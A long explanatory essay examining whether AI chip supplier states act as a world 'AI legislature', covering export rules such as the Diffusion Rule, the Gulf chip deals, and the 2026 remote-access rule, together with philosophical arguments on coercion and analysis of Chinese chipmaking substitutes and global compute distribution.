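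A defender of the suppliers can also argue that a state with the right to refuse a sale has the right to set conditions on it, because a buyer who rejects the conditions ends up in the same position as if the state had refused to sell.

American constitutional lawyers have long distrusted the move from withholding something to making rules for those who want it. The US government used to fund organizations fighting HIV abroad only if they adopted a policy opposing prostitution. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that the government could not demand this of American organizations, although it could have refused to fund them at all. In 2020 the court held that their foreign affiliates had no such protection. The government could therefore impose a condition on foreigners that it could not impose on Americans, which is roughly what critics fear about chips.

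The comparison with a seller is also flawed because the government is not selling anything. Nvidia usually wants to make the sale, and officials step in between two willing parties. The defender can reply that a government has authority over its own companies and that the effect on foreign buyers is a side effect. This reply works for chips that an American company ships from California, but it works less well for chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan and sends to Brazil, because the United States claims the power to control those too.

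### Cohen on property and sovereignty

The American philosopher Morris Cohen attacked the seller's argument in a 1927 essay, "Property and Sovereignty". Roman lawyers had distinguished *dominium*, the ownership of things, from *imperium*, the rule of people. Cohen argued that *dominium* can turn into *imperium*.

Cohen concluded that "dominion over things is also imperium over our fellow human beings" because owning something mainly means having a state-enforced right to exclude others from it. Anyone else who needs the thing must get the owner's consent, and the owner can ask for obedience as well as money. In Genesis, Laban controls his daughters and cattle, so Jacob has to work for him to get them.

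An owner's power over others depends on how badly they need what is owned and whether they can get it elsewhere. The owner of a village's only well can give orders, but couldn't if the villagers had nineteen other wells to draw from. Cohen's argument therefore applies to chips only to the extent that outside states cannot do without the suppliers, and the critics' next premise is that they can't.

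Cohen was writing about factory owners, at a time when American courts often struck down labour laws in the name of property and free contract. He thought that owners' power over other people, like any government's, needs justification and limits, though he did not want to abolish property. By his argument, refusing to sell chips is a form of power that suppliers have to defend, and he leaves open whether they can. But the argument doesn't make every owner a rule-maker, because a supplier that answered yes or no to each request without giving reasons would have a great deal of power over buyers and issue no rules.

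### Threats, offers and the baseline

In his essay "Coercion" (1969), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how a threat differs from an offer, since both have the form "if you do this, I will do that". He answered that a threat makes the consequences of someone's choice worse than they would have been in the normal course of events, while an offer makes them better. A rational person would usually welcome an offer and would rather not receive a threat.

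Whether a proposal is an offer or a threat then depends on the baseline, meaning what would have happened otherwise. Nozick imagined a slave whose owner beats him every day. One day the owner says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain job. This is an offer compared with what the slave expects, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is no beatings at all. Nozick suggested that when the two baselines differ, the right one is whichever the person receiving the proposal prefers.

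A condition on a chip sale works as a command if declining it leaves the buyer worse off than it had reason to expect, or worse off than it had a right to be. The buyer's expectations are fairly easy to establish because export rules have dates, but its rights are harder to establish. The main world trade treaty generally forbids members to limit exports by quota, but lets them protect what they consider their essential security interests in certain circumstances. China challenged the American chip controls under these rules in December 2022. According to Vipra's *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, China accused the United States of using security measures to keep a commercial lead.

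Coercion and legislation can also occur separately. A government can threaten a single country without making any general rule, and it can publish general rules that buyers are happy to accept.

### From plain refusal to controls inside the chip

A plain refusal contains no condition, so in Nozick's terms it is neither a threat nor an offer. It may still do a lot of damage. When the United States cut off advanced chips in October 2022, Chinese companies lost a supply they had counted on. But they had no way to comply, and it's hard to call something a rule for buyers if they cannot follow it.

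A sale with an end-use promise differs from a refusal to sell because it restricts what the buyer can do. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that issues export licences, moved some chip sales to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. The Federal Register text limited shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number sold for use in the United States. It also required the buyer to screen its own customers so that unauthorized users could not reach the chips remotely. Chinese buyers had expected a refusal, so this was an offer, but the screening condition was still a rule, and it affected companies that had bought nothing from Nvidia.

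The supplier can go further and ask the buyer's government to change its security or investment policy. The condition then covers decisions that have little to do with how anyone uses a particular chip, such as whether a parliament passes a law or a sovereign wealth fund invests in the supplier's economy.

Exporting states can also build conditions into the hardware. To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require exported AI chips to have some way of verifying their location. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that in July 2026 senators planned to add the act to the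 annual defence bill.

A chip that reports its location doesn't stop its owner from doing anything, although it makes other rules easier to enforce. A chip that needs a renewable digital licence to run gives much stronger control. Its maker, or a government that instructs the maker, could tighten the terms years after the sale. An owner that had already built a data centre would then face a threat, whichever baseline is used, because it had paid for chips that worked. It also couldn't disobey and then argue its case in court, because the chips would stop working.

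Vipra objects that the United States could impose such controls on the whole world by making them a condition of export. One government would then decide what advanced AI training everyone else may do. She also predicts *function creep*, in which officials gradually use a tool beyond its original purpose. Her example is facial recognition, which police introduce to find missing children and end up using for mass surveillance. Other countries could not check whether the United States was making unmonitored chips for itself. She does not show that anyone intends this, but a country deciding whether to depend on such chips would want to know.

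Supporters would limit what the chips record. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, suggest recording snapshots of a model's weights, or whether a training run has passed a size threshold, but not the training data. They hope this would let a regulator check whether a company is training the model it claims to be training. Such limits would help with privacy, but they would not settle who sets the threshold. Some proposals would share that decision among several states.

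### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States came closest to writing worldwide rules for AI chips in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country. Its exceptions sorted countries into three groups, which commentators called tiers. Companies had until 15 May to start complying.

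The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners. Six of these were the other supplier states, counting Germany and the United Kingdom. The remaining twelve were Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Italy, Spain, Belgium, Ireland, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland. Companies based in the top tier could generally buy chips without a licence once they certified that they would follow certain requirements. The bottom tier contained Macau and the countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, which stayed under the existing strict controls. All other countries were in the middle tier, and the rule capped how much computing power they could import.

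The caps were set in total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

| Limit for the middle tier | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases by one buyer in a year without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Licensed purchases by one country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
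| The same, if the government gave security assurances | up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

An approved company had to meet American security standards, and its chips did not count against the country's cap. The bureau set the company limits about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need. American officials therefore chose how far behind the leaders an approved company in India or Brazil should be.

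The rule also restricted companies from top-tier countries. If they wanted a general authorization to build data centres around the world, they could put no more than 25 per cent of their AI computing power outside the top tier, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. A company with a million H100s could have placed at most 70,000 in Indonesia, for example. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

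Some of its provisions restricted how the chips could be used after the sale. A Japanese buyer had to certify that it would not rent companies outside the top tier enough computing power to train one of the most advanced models. The rule also covered the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, even if a foreign company had trained them abroad on chips subject to American law. A French developer would have needed an American licence to send such weights to an Indian company, and the bureau would have refused it by default. The seller's argument is very weak in this case, because the French company would be selling its own product.

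The rule had most of the features of legislation. It was general, published, and backed by penalties. It applied to foreign companies as well as American ones, and the bureau claimed legal authority over what they did. But it was much narrower than a country's laws, and the bureau emphasized that the controls would "not affect the vast majority of AI technology". Anyone could still use advanced models over the internet, and the rule did not restrict models whose developers had published the weights.

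On Nozick's account, the cap counted as a threat for a middle-tier country such as Poland. Polish companies had been able to import these chips without American permission, and they would not have chosen to give that up for a limit of 50,000. The chance to double the cap in return for promises from the Polish government gave back part of what the rule had taken away, so it looks like an offer only if one starts from the cap rather than from the position a month earlier.

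### Protests and withdrawal

The rule put ten European Union members in the top tier and 17 in the middle one. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists the 17, including Poland, Portugal, Austria, Greece and the three Baltic states. Members of the parliament complained that the rule divided the single market, in which goods are supposed to move freely. A German company would have needed American permission to move a large batch of chips to a data centre in Prague.

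On the day the rule came out, two senior members of the European Commission protested in *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". According to eeNews Europe's *Europe joins protests against Biden’s AI chip sales restrictions*, Nvidia called the rule "sweeping overreach", and the American chip industry's trade association also objected. Even some top-tier countries had reasons to be suspicious. Bernabei and colleagues quote a French government commission that accused an earlier American AI order of "reinforcing American dominance by slowing the development of foreign AI capabilities".

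On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". The announcement also included guidance that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world violated American export controls, on the theory that Huawei had obtained the chips illegally. This told companies everywhere not to use a Chinese product that no American was selling, though the Commerce Department soon softened the wording to a warning about the risks.

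The rule's withdrawal is weak evidence that outside states have influence, though a defender of the suppliers can cite it. These states complained, and the Commerce Department withdrew the rule within four months, but a new president had taken office and the industry's most powerful company also opposed the rule. The department had no obligation to listen to Poland. Because the rule never took full effect, there is also no evidence of how far foreign companies and governments would have obeyed it.

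### The Gulf agreements

The Trump administration preferred individual deals. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed on an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. According to the White House, the UAE promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, including protections against diverting chips. It also promised to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Reuters reported a preliminary plan for the UAE to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies operating there.

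G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment, including Huawei's, from its systems to keep its access to American technology. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. That week Saudi Arabia also raised its promised investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion, though the pledge covered much more than AI.

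Compared with what the Gulf states could otherwise have expected, these agreements were offers. The Gulf states had needed American licences since 2023, and the licences had been slow to arrive, so the agreements improved their position. Their governments also had a good deal to bargain with, above all money and cheap energy. The agreements look more like contracts than legislation, since each applied only to the country that signed it.

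In one way, however, the Gulf agreements went further than the Diffusion Rule. Unlike a promise to guard chips against smuggling, a promise to finance data centres in America does nothing to secure the chips or make AI safer, and is better understood as part of the price. This is the power Cohen described: the owner of something scarce can ask for almost anything in return. Individual deals also make it harder for a poorer country to know how to get the same treatment, whereas under the Diffusion Rule, harsh as it was, officials in Ghana could read the cap that applied to them.

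### American rules in late 2026

The Commerce Department did not formally repeal most of the Diffusion Rule until 19 November 2026, when it published a replacement that took effect the same day. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the replacement kept one important part: the foreign direct product rule for advanced AI chips still applies worldwide, although the United States no longer requires a licence for every destination.

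| Buyer or user | Licence for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Buyers in countries listed as security, missile or arms-embargo concerns, including China and the Gulf states | Required |
| Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Required, except for qualifying American-owned companies |
| Companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, wherever they operate | Required |
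| Data centres anywhere that provide significant computing power to those companies | Required |
| Most other buyers, for example in Poland or Kenya | Generally not required |

The requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad predates the Diffusion Rule and remained in force after the rule was suspended, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the department added the five named countries because it saw a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there would pass chips on. For most of the world, the present system is much less restrictive than the one Biden's officials designed. A Kenyan university can generally order chips without U.S. government approval, unless the seller knows of a prohibited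 use.

The provision on data centres is new. The department had held since a 2009 advisory opinion that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore legally rent chips in Malaysia that it could not import. The rule now requires a licence if the exporter, or anyone who later transfers the chips, knows that a data centre will provide such companies with more than 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H100s, a small fraction of a large data centre. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to close this loophole.

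Suppose a Malaysian company legally bought 5,000 H100s in 2024 and rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese customer. No American is involved, and Malaysian law allows it. The company now has until mid-February 2027 to get an American licence or, in the rule's words, "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster notes that the controls also apply to later changes in how a data centre uses its chips, even if the current holder had no part in the original sale. The United States is claiming something closer to legislative authority than to a contractual right, because the rule binds whoever has the chips, whether or not they signed a contract.

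This is the best current evidence for the fourth premise. The rule is general, applies to foreigners in their own countries and carries a penalty, and the department treats compliance as a legal duty. Under Nozick's test it is also a threat to the Malaysian company, because the company had reason to expect it could keep serving its customers.

Singapore's reaction suggests how governments treat such a rule. The Commerce Department's announcement is dated 15 November 2026, the day Singapore, as one of America's partners, signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technologies. According to Ang's *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026), Singapore replied that it did not condone companies using their links with the country to evade "the laws of other countries", and that it was discussing the details with American officials. Its government neither called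 the law its own nor encouraged anyone to ignore it. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026), experts said the restrictions could hold back AI in the region but might also lead governments there to tighten their own oversight.

### Comparison with the Brussels Effect

If Southeast Asian governments did tighten their oversight, they would be following a familiar pattern. In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the EU's ability to set standards far outside Europe the *Brussels Effect*. The EU regulates what companies may sell in its own market, which is too large for most of them to ignore. Companies often find it cheaper to make one product for the whole world than a separate one for Europe, and foreign governments may then copy the European rule. For instance, the EU required phones to have USB-C charging ports from the end of 2024, and Apple switched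 its new iPhones to USB-C in most of the world in 2023.

Europe's charger rule sets terms for sellers, and few people think it makes Europe a world government. Defenders of the suppliers can fairly ask why setting terms for buyers is worse.

One difference is that the EU mostly regulates what enters Europe, while the United States is regulating what happens elsewhere. A Brazilian manufacturer that sells phones only in Brazil can ignore the European rule, but a Brazilian data centre that serves a Chinese customer from Brazil would risk losing its supply of chips if it ignored the American one.

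The difference is less clear for personal data. The EU lets data flow freely only to countries whose privacy protection it considers adequate, which also sorts countries into groups and encourages them to change their laws. Japan accepted extra rules for European data before the EU approved it in 2019. But those conditions apply to information about Europeans and protect them, and the EU represents Europeans. The United States can make a similar argument about security, since somebody could use a model trained in Malaysia to attack Americans. That argument reasonably justifies some rules, but the rules it justifies govern conduct abroad, so anyone who makes it can no longer claim that the United States is only declining to sell.

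### What chip controls cannot reach

Export officials can count chips, ask who owns them and sometimes find out where they are. With suitable hardware, they might also learn that a company has trained a very large model. These abilities are well suited to enforcing rules on large-scale training and on data centres that run AI for many users.

Chip controls are much less useful for most other things governments want from AI law. A licensing officer in Washington cannot tell from a shipment whether an employer in São Paulo will use AI to monitor its workers, or whether a chatbot in Jakarta will insult the president. Brazil and Indonesia can write their own laws on these matters. Small models that run on ordinary computers can also be used to invade people's privacy or spread propaganda, and the supplier states have hardly any control over those models. Even the Diffusion Rule would have left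 nearly all of this to national governments.

A supplier could get around this limit by selling chips only to countries that adopted its preferred laws on speech or labour, much as the UAE's chips came with promises about investment. The closest example so far is the declaration in favour of growth-oriented AI policy that the United States promoted through Pax Silica in June 2026, but there is no public evidence that it made chip sales depend on signing. For now, "AI legislature" describes the United States only in the field of advanced chips and large data centres. It fits the other supplier states less well, since they mostly license their own exports and lack the legal tools to control those exports once they are abroad.

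## Whether other states can do without the suppliers

The critics' fifth premise is that outside states cannot do without the suppliers. The company running the Malaysian data centre may lose its American chips, but it will obey an American rule only if that loss would hurt its business. How much it would hurt depends on what the company could buy instead.

### What makes a buyer dependent

A state's *dependence* on a supplier is the money and time it would lose by turning to its best alternative. The alternative may be another seller, a domestic substitute or going without. The American sociologist Richard Emerson argued in "Power-Dependence Relations" (1962) that one party's power over another equals the other's dependence on it. A supplier's power therefore shrinks as substitutes improve, even if the supplier changes nothing.

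Suppose a country gains $100 million a year from the suppliers' chips and could develop a substitute worth $80 million a year, but only after four years. Over ten years, losing the suppliers would cost it $400 million during the wait and $120 million afterwards, or $520 million in all. A government that cared only about money would accept any condition that cost less than that. Delay matters more than quality in this case, because the suppliers could still demand up to $400 million if the substitute took four years but worked as well as the original, compared with $200 million if the $80 million substitute were ready at once.

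In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye drew a related distinction between *sensitivity*, which is how much a cut-off hurts a country before it adjusts, and *vulnerability*, which is how much it still hurts afterwards. In the example, the country loses $100 million a year before adjusting and $20 million a year afterwards.

### China's chip industry

China has the strongest reason to look for substitutes, and EUV lithography is the hardest stage to replace. In *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, Jacobs relays a Reuters report that a team of scientists in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, finished a prototype in early 2025. The machine nearly fills a factory floor. It could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. According to Asia Times, Beijing wants chips from it by 2028, though Reuters' sources thought 2030 more realistic.

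In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented an EUV light source that it says uses 90 per cent Chinese components. It produces 15 watts (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*), while the sources in ASML's commercial machines produce several hundred. A weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer, so a factory would make far fewer chips an hour. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that China publicizes such prototypes partly to persuade Washington that export controls are futile.

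China is further along with DUV. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, June 2026) used ASML's history to project that Chinese immersion DUV machines would reach large-scale commercial use in the mid-2030s, with EUV following in the late 2030s. Less than six weeks later, The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai was already mass-producing immersion machines, and that SMIC and two other Chinese chipmakers would receive the first ones in 2026. ASML's shares fell by more than 7 per cent, according to ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026).

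The news weakens the forecast less than it seems to, because Low and colleagues were predicting when factories would use Chinese machines to make 7-nanometre chips in bulk, which comes well after the first deliveries. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese production at about five machines a year, against ASML's 130. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, and at five a year its own industry would need 36 years to make that many. Output will presumably grow, but the machines may also need foreign parts. One Chinese model, which SMIC was still testing in September, uses lenses from Germany's Zeiss, according to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). Zeiss, however, says it sells lithography lenses only to ASML.

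Without EUV, SMIC has to print its finest layers in several passes, which is slow and expensive. Its most advanced process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. The TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million, and TSMC will probably keep this twofold lead until 2030.

Memory is currently an even tighter limit. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the American controls of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce this kind of memory in quantity. On Epoch AI's median estimate, Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Only about 240,000 of them would use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, while 750,000 would use a slower kind of memory and 510,000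 would use stockpiled or smuggled stacks.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips made in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Speed of a leading chip (4-bit operations per second) | 2 quadrillion | 13.5 quadrillion |
| Total output in 2026, in H100 equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million |
| Total output in 2028, if Huawei uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory | about 1 million | nearly 100 million |

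In these estimates from Epoch AI, Huawei's output barely grows between 2026 and 2028 because the 2028 figure leaves out foreign memory. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories could supply, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would still make 11 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2028. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of Nvidia's expected output in 2028. Somala and Bye (2026) conclude in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will almost certainly not close the gap by 2030.

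Chinese companies' sales inside China look much better, but market share is a poor measure of independence, because Huawei's share rises whenever export controls stop Nvidia from selling. In the first half of 2026 Nvidia had 34 per cent of China's market for data-centre AI chips and Huawei had 28 per cent, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese designers together have passed half the market, although Nvidia still leads in training the most advanced models. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still had to go back to Nvidia's.

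China also has few chips to spare for other countries, because domestic demand exceeds Huawei's production. In 2025 Huawei offered small numbers of an older model to buyers in the Gulf and Thailand. A Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to install 3,000 Huawei chips, but her office withdrew the statement a day later.

By the definition above, China is heavily dependent, since its substitutes are years away and much weaker. Yet this dependence has not made its government very obedient. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying even the weaker chips that Nvidia could still sell them. Beijing apparently values self-sufficiency enough to put up with worse chips for years. The calculation in dollars leaves out this preference.

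### The Gulf states and India

The Gulf states cannot make advanced chips, but they can afford to buy them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's products. At that price, the five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi would cost at least $250 billion. The emirate's sovereign wealth funds hold well over $1 trillion.

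The Gulf can also offer cheap energy in return for chips, but this gives it less leverage than it used to. Electricity was the most common limit on new data centres in 2024 and 2025, but by 2026 the tightest limit was chip production, according to CNAS.

The Gulf states would struggle to buy as many chips from China as they want. Matching the raw speed of 500,000 Nvidia B300s, the yearly number in the UAE's preliminary plan, would take about 3.4 million of Huawei's Ascend 950s, more than twice the number of AI chips Huawei will make in 2026. Matching the 35,000 chips that Washington licensed for the Emirati company G42 would take about 236,000 Ascends, nearly a sixth of Huawei's 2026 output. Beijing could conceivably spare that many to win an important customer.

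A buyer can get better terms by having an alternative supplier, even one it never uses. American officials have an interest in keeping Huawei out of the Gulf, and Gulf governments know it. G42 gave up part of this bargaining advantage when it agreed to remove its Chinese equipment.

India has a large economy but a low income per person, and it has political reasons to avoid Chinese suppliers. Indian and Chinese soldiers fought a deadly clash on their border in 2020, and India has since kept Huawei out of its 5G networks. By late 2025 its national AI programme was offering researchers and start-ups subsidized access to about 38,000 AI chips, nearly all American-designed. Tata is building a large fab in Gujarat, but it will make chips at 28 nanometres and above, a technology more than a decade old.

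India's influence comes from its enormous market and its engineers, who make up about a fifth of the world's chip designers. American companies would lose a lot if they left the country, so India can probably get chips on decent terms. But it would still need many years to replace its suppliers.

### Where the world's AI compute is

Most countries can neither build a chip industry nor offer the suppliers anything comparable. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins mapped what these countries have. In October 2023 they checked the websites and customer interfaces of six large cloud companies, three American and three Chinese. They recorded which Nvidia chips a customer could rent in each of 187 *cloud regions*, clusters of data centres near a particular city. They also interviewed ten experts.

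They distinguished chips good for training new models (the A100 from 2020 and the H100 from 2023) from the V100, a 2017 chip better suited to running finished models. They counted Taiwan and Hong Kong separately.

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The two largest hosts | 2 | United States, China |
| Others with training-grade chips | 15 | Japan, Germany, India, Singapore |
| Only V100s | 13 | Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Taiwan |
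| Cloud regions, but none of these chips | 9 | Poland, Philippines, UAE |
| No cloud region from the six companies | All the rest | Kenya, Bangladesh, Bolivia |

Lehdonvirta and colleagues call the countries with training-grade chips the Compute North, those with only V100s the Compute South, and those with neither the Compute Desert. The United States and China had 49 of the 101 regions with AI chips. Outside the United States, only the Netherlands had a region with H100s.

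A government can regulate AI through the data centres on its territory, for example by requiring an audit before a company trains a model there. Countries in the Compute South are better placed to decide which finished systems may run locally. Countries in the Compute Desert can do neither through public clouds. Regulating AI through local data centres is a different power from controlling the supply of chips. Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, but it is in the Compute South because in 2023 the six companies rented out only old ones there.

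The census counted regions rather than chips, and the experts thought American regions had more chips of each type, so the real gap in chips is probably wider. The census also left out Google's own chips, private clusters and government computers. It placed Finland in the Compute Desert even though Finland hosts LUMI, a European supercomputer with 11,912 AMD processors.

Later counts show a similar concentration. In June 2025 the New York Times, using data from Oxford researchers, reported that 32 countries had large AI data centres. American companies operated 87 of these centres, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance in its data set and China had 15 per cent, although the data covered only a minority of the world's AI supercomputers.

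The expert interviews suggest two reasons for this pattern. New chips may reach distant markets later, in which case the gap should narrow. Or companies may prefer to put their training capacity in a few places, because a developer in Nairobi can send a training job to Virginia at little extra cost. That would keep most compute where it is now. Distance matters more for running a finished model, because users notice delays when the server is far away.

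For the poorest countries, money and electricity are bigger obstacles than export licences. A one-gigawatt data centre would cost roughly two-fifths of Kenya's annual economic output. Lifting every export control would not bring Kenya many more chips, because its buyers generally don't need a licence. Kenya depends on the suppliers in that it has no other source, but for now they ask very little in return.

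### Ways to manage with less

A state that cannot replace the suppliers may still be able to avoid some of their rules.

| Partial exit | What it escapes | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | The developer's power to cut off a user | Limits on the chips used to run the model and train its successor |
| Rented cloud capacity | The cost of importing chips and building a data centre | The provider's terms, and the laws of its home state and the host state |
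| Older chips | Licence rules that cover only faster chips | Restrictions on named buyers and military uses |
| Smaller models | Rules that apply only to very large training runs | Few chip rules, but the models are less capable |

The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes its weights, so anyone can download and run it. DeepSeek's R1, one such model, has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, so a university could run R1 on one machine, and nobody abroad could switch it off. A service for millions of people would need far more hardware. The university would also depend on others to keep publishing better models, and training those models requires large clusters of chips.

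Renting AI chips avoids the expense of a data centre but adds another company that can refuse service. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU, but not India, imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. The dispute involved ordinary office software, but a customer renting AI chips could be cut off in the same way. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that cloud companies must obey the laws of their home countries as well as those of the countries where they operate. Switching to a Chinese cloud would expose the customer to Chinese law instead.

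Older chips can run many models, but they are inefficient for training. A V100 does about 125 trillion operations a second on a common kind of AI arithmetic, and an H100 about 990 trillion. Eight V100s therefore roughly match one H100 while using more than three times as much electricity. Chips also do not necessarily become cheaper as they age. CNAS reported in May 2026 that the H100 cost more to rent than it had several years earlier.

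Using smaller models does the most to reduce a state's dependence on the suppliers. A model with 8 billion parameters can fit into about 4 gigabytes and run on a laptop. It may be good enough for translation or for answering questions about crop diseases, and improvements in training keep making such models better. But a government that wanted the best available system for scientific research or cyber defence would find a small model a poor substitute.

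These options let a state use AI without asking the suppliers each time. The state still needs the suppliers to train a leading model, because that takes a huge number of recent chips, whether bought or rented.

### Allocation in the chip shortage of 2026

When chips are plentiful, a government that wants to keep them from a country has to refuse a licence. In a shortage, it may only need to help other buyers get chips first.

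In November 2025 TSMC's chief executive said demand for its advanced chips was about three times what it could produce. According to CNAS, TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity, and customers have booked all the capacity of its planned fourth Arizona fab before construction has started. Long contracts tie up much of the supply, so a newcomer may be unable to buy more at any price. TSMC also reserves capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even when others would pay more.

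Suppose factories can make 100,000 chips, American buyers want 200,000 and foreign buyers want 100,000. If everyone gets the same fraction of their order, foreign buyers receive about 33,000. If the American government gets sellers to serve American buyers first, foreign buyers receive none, even though no official has refused a licence.

A chipmaker's decision about which customers to supply first becomes political when a government influences it. Without government involvement, Nvidia would still have to ration chips and would probably favour rich customers, but that would not be political centralization. CNAS argues that allocation is zero-sum and that the United States and its allies should prioritize exports to democracies over authoritarian states. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern.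 The US Senate included the act in its version of the 2025 defence bill, but negotiators dropped it from the final version.

CNAS's advice may be sensible for American security, and it would favour many outside states. But it would also make a foreign buyer's access depend on an American judgement about the buyer's political system. A borderline democracy could be given lower priority without a published decision it could challenge.

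The shortage also hurts people inside the supplier states, since high prices threaten to shut out American academics. The shortage may be temporary. TSMC's chief executive said in April 2026 that supply would not meet demand until 2027, while the head of SK hynix thought the memory shortage could last until 2030.

### China's rare-earth controls

An outside state can also try to make the suppliers depend on it. China has done this with rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets, lasers and some chipmaking materials. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply.

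On 9 October 2025, China's Ministry of Commerce adopted a rule much like the American rules on foreign-made goods. Companies outside China would need a Chinese permit to export certain products containing even trace amounts of some Chinese rare earths, according to *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The ministry would review applications case by case if the material was for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, advanced memory chips, or the machines that produce them. The same review applied to AI with potential military uses, according to *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Jones Day.

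China suspended the October measures for a year after President Trump met President Xi in South Korea. As part of the same truce, the United States suspended a new rule that extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its lists. China therefore won a change in American export law, which the Dutch had struggled to get in the case of ASML, but the main limits on advanced chips stayed in place.

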